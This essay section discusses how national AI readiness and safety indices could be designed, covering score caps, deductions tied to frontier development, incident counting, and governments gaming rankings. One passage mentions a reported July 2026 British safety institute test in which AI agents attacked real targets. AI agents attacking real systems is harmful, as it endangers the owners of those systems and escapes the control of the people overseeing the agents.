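Changing the weights would strengthen the geometric average, but reweighting also has limits. Dubey and Chakraborty, at India's National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, propose an index that combines AI patents per person, venture capital as a share of GDP, and the International Monetary Fund's preparedness score. When they replaced equal weights with weights derived statistically from the data, the new results correlated above 0.99 with the old ones. All three components favour rich countries with strong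 technology industries, and none separately measures safeguards, so new weights could change little.

Dubey and Chakraborty also take logarithms of patents and investment to reduce the skew in the data. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 billion dollars to 2 billion raises a country's score as much as going from 100 billion to 200 billion. This would also answer part of the complaint that rankings reward capability without limit, because each extra dollar would count for less, although more would still count as better.

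### A minimum score

A blunter method would be to cap the total score of any country with low Resilience. If countries scoring below 50 on Resilience could not total more than 60, the United Arab Emirates, which scored 43.15 on Resilience, would fall from 19th to a tie for 41st with Malaysia, Serbia and Thailand. More computing power would not lift any of the four above the cap.

The cap would give the Emirates a strong reason to improve. Raising Resilience to 50 adds 0.7 points to their total today, but would add 10.5 under the cap. However, the result depends on where the minimum is set. If it were 43 instead of 50, the Emirates would pass and keep 19th place. Nobody has evidence that a country scoring 50 on Resilience is adequately protected and one scoring 49 isn't, so the index maker would choose the minimum more or less arbitrarily, under pressure from every government just below it.

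A single minimum is also too low for the countries that matter most. The United States scores 28 points above a minimum of 50. A minimum high enough to constrain the United States would also fail Ethiopia, which scores 49.09 and has no frontier developers to supervise.

### Requirements that rise with frontier development

Countries that build more could be held to a higher standard of Resilience. The table's last row does this crudely, by subtracting one point from a country's total for every point by which its Resilience falls short of its Development and Diffusion. The United States falls short by 9.88 points, and losing them would put it second, behind France. Austria and Ethiopia have no shortfall, so they lose no points.

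This is the only design in the table in which more capability can lower the total. If the United States gained one point on Development and Diffusion, its total would rise by 0.25 through the average and fall by 1 through the deduction, a net loss of 0.75. Extra capability would still raise the total if the deduction were less than 0.25 per point.

The arithmetic is only a rough guide, because a score of 78 on Resilience isn't equivalent to a score of 78 on Development and Diffusion. Finland also loses a point under the rule, even though it had no notable AI models in 2025, because Development and Diffusion measures the whole AI industry rather than frontier systems.

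A better version would base a country's specific duties on what it hosts. A country that only uses AI might need a channel for reporting incidents and an emergency plan. A country that hosts a frontier developer would also need the legal power to test models before release, inspect the developer's security and order a halt. The developers' own records could help to judge whether those powers work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's company grades, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral is French, and France has the second-highest Resilience score in the world, 88.63. Under this approach, France would have to explain what its institutions were doing about Mistral.

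Someone would have to decide which developers count as frontier developers and which country is responsible for each. The *Global Index for AI Safety*, for example, assigns Google DeepMind to Britain, although its owner is American. Only a few countries would face the strictest duties, so the result would be more like an inspection report on those countries than a ranking of 195. That seems about right for catastrophic risk, though it would be hard to persuade the other 190 governments to accept it.

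### Bands and profiles

Ranks exaggerate small differences, such as the 0.14 points between the Emirates and Austria. Broad bands avoid this except near their edges. If Oxford Insights used ten-point bands, Finland (70.3) would be in a higher band than the Emirates (69.9). Bands would at least stop a government from announcing a rise of two or three places as an achievement. They can also keep up the pressure to improve, as the tiers in the American trafficking report do.

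A profile is more informative than a band because it shows where a country is strong and weak. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators in four pillars: AI development, the environment for governing AI, governance instruments such as laws, and the effectiveness of governance. It sorts countries into three tiers by total score and into four types by profile. "All-round Leaders" such as the United States and China score well on everything, while "Foundation Seekers" such as India and South Africa score low, especially on development and instruments. "Governance Overachievers" such as France have stronger rules than their AI research would predict. In "Governance Shortfallers", including Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, AI is advancing faster than the rules for it.

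That last label is close to what critics of the rankings want, because it compares governance with development. AGILE states as a design principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development", but its total score doesn't follow that principle. The score is a plain average of the four pillars, one of which is AI development, so more data centres, supercomputers and investment raise it whether or not a country's governance keeps up.

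Levy Yeyati would go further and stop ranking countries for most purposes. A conventional composite index would give a baseline for comparing countries, while an Adaptive AI Readiness Index (AARI) would measure each country against goals it had chosen. The AARI would cover basics such as electricity, education and competent institutions, as well as capacity to adapt, for every country. Each country would then pick modules for innovation, economic growth, social resilience or development, and set the weights after consulting businesses and citizens. Volunteer countries would test the idea in the first year. Regional bodies such as the Inter-American Development Bank would give technical help but would not score countries.

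The AARI is meant to stop governments from investing just to do well on the index, and the reasoning is sound. Uruguay can close a gap in its digital services without overtaking Estonia, so the two countries don't have to compete. Levy Yeyati also wants to keep the results out of lending decisions, which would remove another reason to game them.

The AARI could make matters worse, though, in a country with frontier developers. Its government could choose the innovation module, which would track commercialisation speed and the share of research money going to high-risk, high-reward projects, and leave out the social resilience module, which includes independent audits of high-risk systems. None of the four modules is about catastrophic risk. Letting countries choose how they are measured works much better for Uruguay's public services, where the consequences fall mostly within the country,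 than for frontier AI.

### Whether recorded incidents should lower a score

The AGILE Index lowers a country's score for AI-related harm. One of its 17 dimensions, AI Risk Exposure, counts recorded AI incidents, both in total and relative to GDP. Zeng and colleagues subtract the result from 100 before averaging.

In the AGILE Index, the incident dimension is half of one pillar, and each pillar is a quarter of the total, so incidents can lower a country's score by at most 12.5 points. AI development can raise it by up to 25. A country that went from the lowest to the highest level of both AI development and incidents would gain 12.5 points overall. The index meets the demand that incidents should count, but a country's score can still rise while its AI industry and its incidents grow together.

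A good argument against giving incidents more weight is that the counts depend on reporting. The *Global Index for AI Safety*, which also marks countries down for incidents, uses a count that rose from 366 in 2022 to 3,902 in 2023. AI use grew quickly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but so did press interest in AI, and the count doesn't show how much of the rise came from each. Zeng and colleagues find that poorer countries do slightly better than rich ones on the pillar that contains incidents, partly because their recorded exposure is lower. Some of that difference must be real, since poorer countries use less AI, but some probably reflects fewer journalists and researchers looking for failures.

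Britain's safety institute published a detailed account of the July 2026 test in which AI agents attacked real targets. If an index simply counted incidents, publishing that account would lower Britain's score, while a government that kept a similar incident secret would lose no points. A better index would give points for a law that requires developers to report serious incidents, and deduct points for incidents only when they are severe or when a developer or government tried to hide them.

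### Who decides what is dangerous

People can agree more easily on how many supercomputers a country has than on how well it is protected, and published indices differ widely on protection. Oxford Insights gives Ireland the world's highest Governance score, but the AGILE team calls it a shortfaller. Denmark has the highest Resilience score of any country but ranks 37th of 40 in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. According to Levy Yeyati, China ranks first in the AGILE Index and 32nd in the Global Index on Responsible AI.

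Some of this comes from measuring different things, and some may come from national sympathy. Chinese public research funds paid for the AGILE Index, which places China ahead of the United States by 70.1 to 69.9. Zeng and colleagues say the United States fell to second place because an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI was repealed, which is a fair reason to deduct points in a governance index. But a newer index from a Shanghai research centre ranks the United States first and China second, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

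Better tests of AI systems would narrow the disagreement, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes both evaluation methods and governance frameworks as struggling to keep pace with AI. An index maker who waited for agreed measures of danger would go on publishing capability scores in the meantime, and leaving danger out of an index is also a judgement about how much it matters.

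### Institutions on paper

A safety score gives governments a reason to create whatever it counts. Argentina ranks 13th in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, ahead of Italy and Switzerland, although it took part in none of the ten international safety activities that the index tracks. It owes much of its rank to a body called the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. The index lists this body alongside the British and American safety institutes, which test whether AI is safe, but it is a police unit that uses AI. The source given for the unit is an Argentine government notice about new tools for fighting cybercrime.

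Even when institutions are genuine, counting them soon stops distinguishing countries. All 40 countries in the AGILE Index have a national AI strategy, so the indicator for having one, which is scored either 0 or 100, no longer affects the ranking. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* reports that 30 of 36 member countries have at least one institution responsible for AI in the public sector, while skills, data governance and organisational capacity remain uneven. OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* finds the same pattern in digital government generally, with more progress on strategies and frameworks than on using them consistently.

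Under AGILE's rules, a country earns 100 points for a general AI law in force and 50 for a published draft, whether the law is meant to govern AI or to develop it. A law that promotes AI can therefore score as well as one that restrains it, which is also a weakness of Stanford's count of bills.

An index maker can make this kind of gaming harder by counting institutes' actions instead of the institutes themselves. It could record how many frontier models an institute tested before release, how long it had to test them, and whether any developer changed or delayed a model as a result. Governments and companies would have to disclose much more than they do now. Someone would also have to read the reports, because an institute could raise its count by running many easy tests.

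### Scores that governments don't like

A government that scores badly on safeguards can ignore the result and cite another ranking. India's ministers, for example, can already choose between a ranking that places the country third and one that places it 27th. Publishers have reason to worry about this, because a ranking that few officials cite gets less attention.

Separate scores are the easiest design to ignore, because a country can quote its capability rank and omit the other. A deduction from the total score is harder to avoid, but it gives a leading country more reason to dismiss the whole index. The United States, for example, would lose first place under that design, and it has little need for an index maker's approval.

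Other readers could still use the scores even if the US or Chinese government rejects its own. For example, an Uzbek ministry choosing AI models for its public services would want to know how closely each government supervises its AI companies.
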